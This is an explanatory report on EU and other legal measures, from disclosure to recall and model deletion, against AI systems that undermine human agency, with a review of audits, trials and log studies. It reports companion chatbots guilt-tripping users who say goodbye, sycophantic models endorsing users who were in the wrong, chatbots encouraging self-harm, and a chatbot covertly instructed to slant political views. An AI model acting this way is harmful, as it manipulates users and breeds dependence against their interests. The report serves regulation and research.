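# How regulators can restrict or withdraw AI systems that undermine human agency

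## Human agency and the measures that can protect it

Human agency is a person's ability to form their own judgements, choose between real alternatives and act on the choice. People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems what to believe, what to buy and how to answer a partner, and officials consult them before granting benefits. This mostly helps, but some systems weaken the agency they should support, and governments have begun to restrict such systems or order them off the market. The legal tools come from fields including product safety, data protection and consumer protection, and they range from requiring an on-screen notice to ordering the destruction of the model.

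Researchers have tried to make the idea measurable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is mere scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above nature when they do not really think so, or draft a public comment that does not reflect their position. In the last case, the person has the facts right and knows their own values, but still does something they did not mean to do. This framework concerns outcomes, whereas agency is an ability, which a person can retain after one bad conversation. A regulator has reason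 to care about both, since a single episode can do great damage and a long series of small ones can weaken the ability.

EU law recognises human agency as a principle but gives it little force of its own. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, in the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists "human agency and oversight" first among seven non-binding ethical principles. An authority that wants to act against a system therefore has to link the loss of agency to something more definite, such as a banned practice or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

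### Three routes of harm

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses instead of giving reasons. Suppose a shopping assistant infers from a customer's late-night messages that her marriage has just ended, and offers her an expensive "new start" holiday next to a fake countdown clock. She makes the purchase herself, but the system has impaired her judgement. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) make a similar distinction for generative AI. In their account, rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation takes advantage of cognitive biases or misrepresents information.

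Induced dependence is emotional or practical reliance that a system's design creates and that the user finds hard to end. The typical case is the companion chatbot, a conversational AI system that simulates a continuing personal relationship. Suppose a student decides to delete his account with one. The chatbot pleads with him to stay until morning, saying that it will be all alone and that he promised. He stays, and the same thing happens the following week. Nothing physically stops him from leaving, and he may understand that he is talking to software, but the design has made leaving so painful that it is hardly a real alternative.

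A decision is displaced when a system makes it in place of a person. For example, a benefits officer's software may give each applicant a fraud score and freeze payments to anyone who scores above a threshold. The officer can type a comment in the file but cannot release the money, and after a few months stops reading the files. The officer has lost the power to act on a judgement, and the applicant no longer has a person to convince. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats this kind of displacement as central to "loss of human agency and autonomy". The category covers both people who delegate key decisions and systems whose decisions diminish human control, with effects that range from a feeling of powerlessness to weakened thinking.

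An override button does not necessarily protect human agency. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that making the final choice to use something an AI has produced does not by itself give a user control over the action that follows. Similarly, the formal power to depart from a score does not give an officer control if the officer lacks the time and information to use it. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act's *Recital 73* therefore calls for designs that let people oversee how a system functions throughout its life.

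### Persuasion, usefulness and free delegation

Each way of undermining agency resembles something harmless, and manipulation resembles ordinary persuasion. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official account of the difference. On this account, persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that it is done openly and leaves people able to weigh the information. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even if AI tailors it to the customer. Consent can matter a good deal. For example, a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them.

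Ordinary usefulness can resemble induced dependence, because people rely on many things they would hate to lose. Sharma and colleagues give the example of satellite navigation, which has left most people unable to steer by the stars but no less able to live by their own values. They argue that losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging it authentically or acting on that judgement. Attachment to a chatbot is also not a disorder. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reviews psychological research in which users have varied motives, generally know that no person is there, and often use the chatbot alongside their human relationships.

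Finally, no sharp line separates displaced decisions from delegation that people freely choose. Someone who lets software rebalance her savings has exercised her agency in handing over the task, at least if she knew what she was handing over and can take it back. Because adults sometimes cede authority on purpose, deference alone does not show that a system has undermined their agency. Sharma and colleagues consider instead whether the person ends up with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements and actions that are not their own.

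These distinctions are much harder to apply to an actual product than to state, largely because the same feature can do both good and harm. Human-like warmth makes a companion chatbot worth using, but it also makes users attached. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, suspect that benefit and harm both grow with the degree of human likeness, so no setting gives one without the other. In the European Commission's examples, a companion system that simulates emotion to be more engaging falls outside the EU ban if serious harm and unhealthy attachment are unlikely, while a system that simulates emotion with children, and so fosters unhealthy attachment, can fall inside it. The feature is nearly the same in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at the design would struggle to tell them apart.

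The law tends to protect groups whose vulnerability can be identified in advance, such as children. But Teo and colleagues describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise from the relationship with the chatbot itself, over weeks or months, in people who had no obvious weakness at the start. The harm may also be unintended. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and users approve of reassurance and flattery, so a model can learn to flatter them.

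A regulator also cannot rely only on what users say. In the data that Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This could mean that people misjudge what is good for them in the short run or, as the researchers acknowledge, that they have a robust wish to defer. An authority that removes a service that adults have chosen and say they value overrides their judgement in order to protect it. That will sometimes be justified, but the authority needs evidence of how the system affects people, beyond a conviction that they ought to want something else.

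### The ladder of measures

Authorities can choose from seven kinds of measure, listed here from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | What it does | Applied to a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes a company tell users what the system is or how it works | A notice that the character is software |
| Restriction | Leaves the system available but limits its users, features, uses or hours | Adults only, and no pleading when a user says goodbye |
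| Suspension | Halts the service until the company meets stated conditions | No chats until working age checks are in place |
| Withdrawal | Stops any further offer of the system on the market | No new customers |
| Recall | Reaches systems already supplied, by return, removal from service or disabling their use | Existing accounts stop working |
| Model deletion | Makes a company destroy a model that it built with unlawfully obtained data | The company erases the model it trained on children's private chats |
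| Prohibition of a practice | Outlaws a kind of conduct for every company | No company may exploit children's attachment in ways likely to cause serious harm |

Disclosure costs companies little and is hard to object to, but it is a weak protection for users of companion chatbots because it assumes they will act on the facts they are given. Teo and colleagues point out that people bond with chatbots even when they know what they are talking to. They consider the notice necessary but insufficient, and would prefer companies to be open about how they train their chatbots and the risks of using them.

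Restriction is the broadest category of measure. Fraser and colleagues divide recent rules for companion chatbots into "locks and blocks", which keep out some users or some content, "relational" measures against unhealthy patterns between user and chatbot, and accountability measures for the company. They want all three used together because locks and blocks don't help an adult who has access to a chatbot and cannot stop using it. Of the three routes of harm, induced dependence seems to need relational measures most.

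The ladder ranks measures by severity only approximately. For existing users, an immediate suspension is harsher than a withdrawal that only keeps new users from getting the system. Model deletion, also known as algorithmic disgorgement, may remove a product for only a few months if the company can train a replacement on lawful data. A prohibition applies to everyone but covers only a particular practice, so a product can stay on the market by dropping that practice. An authority does better to consider whom a measure will affect and what it will stop than to rely on its position on the ladder.

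No single body can order every measure, from correcting an AI system to deleting its model. In the EU, market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products on the market. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, they can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and they can restrict or prohibit its supply if the company fails to act. Orders to delete a model are based on data-protection and consumer law.

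### Withdrawal and recall of a service that runs on a server

The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from the law on physical goods, where the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets the general rules for market surveillance. If a kettle is faulty, withdrawal takes it off sale, while recall retrieves the kettles people have already bought.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* adapts the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" to AI. Point 17 defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". Under point 16, a recall is any measure intended to bring a system that deployers already have back to its provider, to end its service or to stop people from using it. The amendment of July 2026 did not change either definition.

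Users of most chatbots have no product to return, because the model runs on computers that the company owns or rents and the user has at most an app that connects to them. Recalling such a service mainly means disabling its use. The company can close accounts, cut off business customers who connect their own software to the model, or refuse connections from a given country. It can do this in an afternoon, much faster than a manufacturer could recall a physical product. If people have downloaded the model itself, the company can't cut off their access this way, and recall is much closer to that of a physical product, where every copy has to be found.

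The definitions of withdrawal and recall leave unclear when supply happens, which could cause trouble. The European Commission treats access through the cloud or a programming interface as a way of making a system available. If supply continues for as long as the company keeps the service running, a withdrawal would cut off existing users too, and would have much the same effect as a recall. If supply is complete once a customer has signed up, a withdrawal stops only new sign-ups, and a recall is needed to reach existing users.

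The other difficulty concerns the word "deployers" in the definition of recall. In the Act, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A clinic that licenses a chatbot is therefore a deployer, but a lonely man who talks to one at night is not. Read literally, recall would cover the clinic's system and not his, although he may be just the person the measure should protect. According to the European Commission, however, authority over a system means responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, and one company can be both provider and deployer. A company that runs its own chatbot for the public arguably fits that description, so an order to disable the system on its servers would count as a recall and would protect every user. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.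 Until it does, a careful authority will specify in the order that new accounts, existing accounts and business access must stop, in which territory and by what date, rather than rely on the word "recall".

### Who can receive an order

Regulators would naturally turn first to the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The provider can change a chatbot's behaviour, close accounts, and retrain or destroy the model. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* raised developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for this risk, reasoning that their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. But there may be more than one provider. Many products are built on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, and the company behind a companion app has often licensed its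 model from another company. If regulators act only against the app, the model remains available to the next app, but an order against the model would affect every product built on it, including the harmless ones.

The deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, matters most for displaced decisions. The benefits office in the example could give its officers back the power to release a payment, and it would not have to wait for the software company to act.

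The remaining parties distribute, host or carry a system that someone else made. An app store can remove an app from its listings, which stops new downloads, but installed copies may keep working and the service may also have a website. A cloud host, which rents out the computers the system runs on, can switch it off for everyone, but the provider may then move to another host. An internet access provider can block the service's addresses for its subscribers. This is useful against a foreign company that ignores orders, but it is a blunt measure, and a determined user can get round it.

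Article 79 of the EU AI Act places its requirements on "operators", a term that covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The definition does not name app stores, cloud hosts or internet access providers. An app store might qualify as a distributor, which is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes a system available on the EU market. A host that only rents out computing power, or a network that only carries traffic, fits that definition much less well, so an authority will usually need powers under another law to give orders to either.

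## Proving that a system undermines agency

To stop a companion chatbot from pleading with users who say goodbye, an authority has to show that the chatbot makes such pleas, that real users receive them, and that the pleas change what users do in a way that harms them. No single kind of evidence shows all three. A test account can record the plea, but it can't show how the plea affects a lonely user. A bereaved family's complaint can show that a death occurred, but it seldom shows what caused it.

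| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with test accounts | How the product behaves under set conditions | How often real users meet the behaviour, and what it does to them |
| Conversation logs | What happens in real use, and how often | Whether the system caused what users went on to do |
| Randomised trial | Whether a feature changes beliefs or behaviour | Rare harms, and harms that take months |
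| Company documents | What the company intended, knew and tested | What users experienced |
| Complaints | That a serious harm may exist, and where to look | How common it is |

### Audits with test accounts

In an audit, investigators open accounts, follow a script and record how the system responds. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the test user's messages. After four exchanges the test user said goodbye, and the researchers saved the app's reply. They ran this test 200 times for each app, using fresh accounts or conversations so earlier chats could not influence the result. Two people then independently classified the 1,200 replies.

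Five of the apps answered with emotional pressure 37.4% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and in others the character grabbed the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never applied pressure, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish's result may be as useful to a regulator as PolyBuzz's, because it shows that a company can offer a companion without pressuring users to stay.

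The pressure appeared after only four exchanges, so it does not depend on a long relationship. But the audit could not show how an app responds to someone who has confided in it for a year. It also measured the share of goodbyes that met with pressure, which is much higher than the share of all conversations that did. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of real chats, although goodbyes were more common in long conversations.

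Auditors can also compare a system's responses with people's. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They used 11,587 requests for advice, disputes and statements about harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

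A company would probably challenge how the rate was calculated, because the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. On general advice questions, the typical model gave fewer than 900 such replies to about 3,000 questions. An authority that uses this method should publish both the number of questions asked and the number of replies counted.

### Randomised trials

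In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a feature, so the groups are otherwise alike on average and the feature can explain a difference between them. De Freitas and colleagues followed their audit with such a trial, in which 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five kinds of pressure from the audit. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after the neutral reply and 98 seconds after reading that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say. The other four messages also kept people longer than the neutral reply.

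Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a pressure message, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. This is good evidence of manipulation when users try to leave, but much weaker evidence of induced dependence, because the trial did not track people over the following weeks to see whether they found the chatbot hard to give up.

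Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on AI flattery with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. The sycophantic model's users rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been and 10% lower on willingness to make amends. The "dependence" in the paper's title is a stated intention to return to the model for similar questions, which was 13% higher among these users. The experiments had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from the disapproval. The researchers had found that participants often read neutral replies as agreement.

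Longer trials are rare. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Of the 2,539 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, only 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they chose. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change. The heaviest users reported more emotional dependence, but they had chosen how long to chat, so that finding is only a correlation.

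### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence under fairly natural conditions. They built a chatbot platform and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

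Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was 0.36.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the covert group never received the message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. The rest received it only in passing remarks. Adjusting for exposure only doubled the estimate, to 0.068. Hidden slant had more effect when the conversation was about the subject itself. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and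 part of the effect remained three weeks later.

These results complicate any legal test based on covertness, because such a test covers the method that moved people least and excludes the one that moved them most. This can still be the right choice, since open persuasion can leave people's judgement intact, and the 21 points do not by themselves show a loss of agency. But an authority cannot infer a large effect from a company's concealment. Where the law also requires significant harm, the authority will need separate evidence of it.

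Openness does not guarantee that people keep control either. The farewell messages were in plain sight, yet they still kept people from leaving when they wanted to. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery affected participants who knew that the advice came from an AI system about as much as those who believed that a person had written it. A test limited to hidden techniques would miss both practices.

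Influence can also be more or less covert. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were less inclined to keep using it. A company might argue that influence people notice is not covert. An authority can avoid much of this dispute by showing that the company did not disclose the instruction. It can also check the chatbot's answers for slant, since any argument the chatbot makes for a policy appears in the text. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors monitor whether answers to the same questions become more politicised.

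The experiment doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless, because it concerned one fairly obscure policy, participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

### Conversation logs

Logs are the best evidence of ordinary use, but companies hold most of them, and obtaining them at scale is a separate enforcement problem. The largest published analysis of lost agency comes from inside Anthropic, where Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, they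 found signs that such distortion had happened, such as a user adopting a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

The rate varies widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential to disempower appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. An authority should therefore ask for figures by subject, because harmless coding conversations lower the overall rate. The study rated each conversation separately, so it could not track dependence that built up over months. It also missed people who regretted following Claude's advice but did not return to say so. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as likely lower bounds.

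In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead examined a few severe cases in depth. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, one of whom died by suicide. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After a romantic message from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long.

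Investigators can learn from these cases what to look for, but not how common it is, since every participant joined the study because of harm. The study also had no comparison group, and the same kinds of message can occur in conversations that harm nobody.

Both teams used language models to classify messages, and an authority that does the same has to check the results by hand. Moore and colleagues' model flagged 133 messages as expressions of violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. Published totals also need checking. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged users who voiced violent thoughts, so anyone relying on this rate should recount the cases first.

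### Company documents and complaints

Internal documents can often show whether an employee wrote the pleas into a companion chatbot's instructions or the model picked them up in training, which an audit of the app cannot reveal. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert treatment was a single undisclosed change to the chatbot's instructions. Eight weeks of surveys barely detected it, but an inspector with a copy of the instructions would have seen it immediately.

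The most valuable documents may be the results of a company's own experiments. Online companies often test a new feature on a random group of users before releasing it to everyone. These tests are randomised trials, usually with far more participants than outside researchers could recruit. If a company tested two goodbye messages and kept the one that delayed more users from leaving, the authority has evidence that the message affected users and that the company knew it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.

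A financial motive is weak evidence that a system undermines agency. Many companion apps earn money from advertising and subscriptions, so their owners gain when people stay longer, but this does not show that any particular feature manipulates anyone. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion AI, separates risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from commercial incentives. It treats the inferred risks as priorities for audit, and that seems the right way to use them in an investigation too.

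Complaints can reveal severe or unfamiliar harms before any study does. Moore and colleagues report that seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards.

But people complain only about harm they recognise. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people each read one of the farewell messages. The clingy and coercive ones made readers want to abandon the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people longest, had no more of this effect than a neutral goodbye. An authority that waits for complaints will therefore tend to find crude manipulation and overlook the more effective kind.

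### Sample size and scale

Suppose a chatbot does serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and an inspector reads a random sample. Each conversation has a 0.999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that all *n* conversations in the sample are harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

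The inspector needs about 3,000 conversations to look for a rare harm. A sample of 200, the number De Freitas and colleagues used for each app, would give only an 18% chance of finding one, though it was large enough to detect pleas that follow a third of goodbyes.

Finding one case does not establish a rate. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain three cases on average, but three cases are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. Finding no cases in a sample that size suggests only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that the company did not choose the sample and that the inspector recognises every case. If the inspector misses one case in ten, the sample has to grow to about 3,300.

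A rate that looks negligible can still mean many victims. If a service has 100 million users and harms 1 in 10,000 of them, the number of people harmed is:

100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000

If a system severely harms one user in 10,000, a trial of ordinary size would probably include none of the people harmed. A trial with 981 participants, the number who finished the ChatGPT trial, would have only about a 9% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 participants. A company therefore cannot refute reports of a rare, severe harm by pointing to a trial of ordinary size that found nothing.

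The first calculation counts conversations and the second counts people, so an authority should not switch between them. Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. If harm is concentrated in the same way, a thousand harmful conversations may involve as few as twenty people.

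### Causation, selection and benefit

A trial can show that a feature changes behaviour on average, but not that it changed the behaviour of a particular person. A court needs evidence about that person before it awards damages to their family, whereas an authority acting against a product can usually rely on the general pattern. The authority's case is strongest if a trial shows that a message changes behaviour, an audit shows that the product sends it, and logs show how many people receive it.

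Users and chatbots can also influence each other. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots were much more likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so. A company could fairly reply that the user started it, but the company still decides how its product responds, and a chatbot that returns every declaration of love may contribute to the user's attachment.

Selection is harder to deal with, because people who use a chatbot heavily may have differed from other people before they began. For example, in a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice mode as in text. When people were randomly assigned to use voice, they found no clear evidence of such a difference. People who wanted emotional conversation had probably chosen voice in the first analysis. An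 authority that had only the conversation logs might have restricted voice mode with little effect.

Randomisation would solve this, but researchers cannot ethically expose people to a feature they expect to cause serious harm. They can instead randomise its removal. If the company withdraws the feature from some users before others, researchers can also compare the two groups over the same weeks.

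The same product may help other users. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. In the ChatGPT trial, participants who began with high emotional dependence became less dependent, and the reduction was larger with the engaging voice than with text. An average can hide large gains for some people and large losses for others, so an authority should ask for results by type of user. It should also test the disputed feature separately from the product. A company can remove guilt-laden goodbyes without removing the companion, so evidence that companionship relieves loneliness does not justify them.

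### Models that change during the inquiry

An investigation may take a year, and a provider can replace a model overnight. Users often do not know which version they used, and Moore and colleagues could not establish it for nine of their 19 participants. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found an apparent rise in conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, particularly after May 2025, in feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic had released new models at about that time, but the mix of people who sent feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

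Investigators can limit the problem by saving full transcripts with the date, model version, account type and settings. They should also keep the script so they can rerun it shortly before the authority decides. If the pleas have disappeared by then, the first audit still proves what the company did, but it no longer describes what users experience. The company could bring the pleas back once the inquiry closes, so the authority should ask for a dated record of every change to the model and its instructions.

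## Banning manipulation and induced dependence by law

An audit can record a chatbot pleading with a user to stay, but this is a breach only if a law forbids it. Legislators have written such laws quite differently. The EU bans influence that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. China treats companion services as a separate kind of product and forbids them to induce dependence. US states mostly impose specific duties, many of which protect only children. The wording determines what an authority has to prove, and so whether it can act before someone is badly hurt.

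The differences are easiest to see with the student whose companion chatbot pleads with him not to delete his account. Suppose he is 22, lonely but in good health, and knows he is talking to software. The model learned to plead during training, and the company never instructed it to.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques (point (a)) or exploit vulnerable people (point (b)). Both bans have applied since February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change their wording.

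Under point (a), an authority has to prove four things:

1. A company placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
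4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Commission's guidelines explain each element. It published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

Supply is easy to prove, whether or not users pay. The Act exempts research before release, but not tests on users in real-world conditions. Open-source systems are not exempt from the ban either.

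It is harder to show that the plea uses a prohibited technique. It is not subliminal, because the student reads every word. It might be deceptive, since the program says it will be lonely when it cannot be, but the company would reply that the student knew this. The remaining possibility is that it could be "purposefully manipulative". Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, argues that these words require proof of intent, which is difficult to find when the behaviour emerged from training.

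The European Commission interprets the ban on manipulative AI broadly. In its view, a technique qualifies if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if no human intended this. A system may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or because the people who rated its answers favoured manipulative ones. The ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. A company does not breach the ban if the behaviour is "merely incidental" and the company took suitable precautions.

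On this reading the student's case probably survives, especially if an audit finds that pleas follow a third or half of all goodbyes, which is hardly incidental. But the guidelines do not bind a court, which could give the word "purposefully" more weight. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The ban is harder to apply to dependence that builds slowly, as in Goutbeek's example of a companion that makes users dependent by agreeing with everything they say. An authority can quote a plea in its decision, but it would struggle to identify a "technique" in six months of agreement.

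The third element, distorted behaviour, requires a substantial effect. In the trial by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective farewell message delayed people by less than two minutes on average. The company would argue, with some justification, that this is a minor influence. The authority would do better to base its case on the student's decision to keep an account he wanted to close. But the trial did not measure cancellations, so the authority would need other evidence, such as the company's tests of what happens when users try to delete their accounts.

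The Commission borrows its standard of proof from EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to change people's decisions. The authority normally considers the average member of the group the system targets, and does not have to show that a certain percentage of the group was swayed. If the manipulation is tailored to individuals, the authority may instead consider how the system affected particular people.

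The student's case would most likely fail on harm. He has lost some evenings and a few months' subscription fees, but he is not ill or in debt. The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. A minor, reversible harm to one healthy adult scores low on nearly all of these factors.

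It is unclear whether dependence counts as significant harm in its own right. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Here the Commission seems to treat dependence as a route to harm. But when it describes a companion that falls outside the ban, it lists "unhealthy attachment and dependency" alongside serious psychological and physical harm, as if they were harms themselves. The student has an arguable case if dependence is itself a harm. Otherwise, the authority has to show that something worse is reasonably likely to follow.

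The authority does not have to show that the worst will happen to this student. Harm to other people counts, the number of people affected is relevant, and the Commission says that harm from addiction-like behaviour may take time to appear. An authority with logs from thousands of users could therefore argue that the same pleas are likely to harm some of them seriously. The company would reply that other events in those users' lives caused the harm, or that it could not have foreseen it. Both replies matter under the guidelines, as do any precautions the company took.

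Clinical evidence would help to answer the company, but Goutbeek writes that researchers who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to register it and get it approved as a medical device. The same patients can use the commercial version without any such check.

The harm threshold also excludes much covert political or commercial persuasion. As Goutbeek notes, being talked into voting for another party or buying another brand does not in itself harm the person. The danger is the power a few companies gain over many people, which a test of significant harm measures poorly.

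If a case fails under point (a), the same transcripts may still support one under EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm.

### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

Under point (b), the authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show an impaired decision, because the law assumes that the people it protects are less able to defend themselves. It must instead show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". It must still show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

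The student's case fails because he is neither a child nor elderly and has no disability. The European Commission expressly excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, although exploiting a lonely person may still breach point (a). Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but a chatbot that pleads with every user does not obviously exploit a particular user's debts.

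If the student were 15, the case would be much stronger. The Commission considers children particularly prone to forming attachments to AI systems, and says that harm acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. It recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain. One of its examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. An adult with a long-term mental illness might also qualify, since the Commission's concept of disability includes lasting mental impairments.

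This leaves a gap for adults who become vulnerable through their relationship with the chatbot, which Teo and colleagues call "emergent vulnerabilities". These adults belong to no protected group when they sign up, and becoming attached to the chatbot does not change that. To protect them, an authority has to rely on point (a) and prove that the system used a prohibited technique.

### Fines and enforcement so far

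A company that breaches either point can be fined up to EUR 35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An AI companion start-up in this category with a turnover of EUR 40 million would therefore face a fine of at most EUR 2.8 million.

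As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision under point (a) or (b). In September, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first checks on prohibited AI practices, including checks on the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The announcement does not indicate a ruling against a manipulative chatbot. A month later, Euronews still described incidents at AI laboratories as the "first enforcement test" of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

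Several factors may explain the lack of decisions. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this system as highly fragmented and decentralised. Goutbeek emphasises that the harm occurs in private conversations, affects users unevenly and changes with each new model. A chatbot may also be less safe in some of the EU's 24 official languages than in English, so one country's audit findings may not hold in another.

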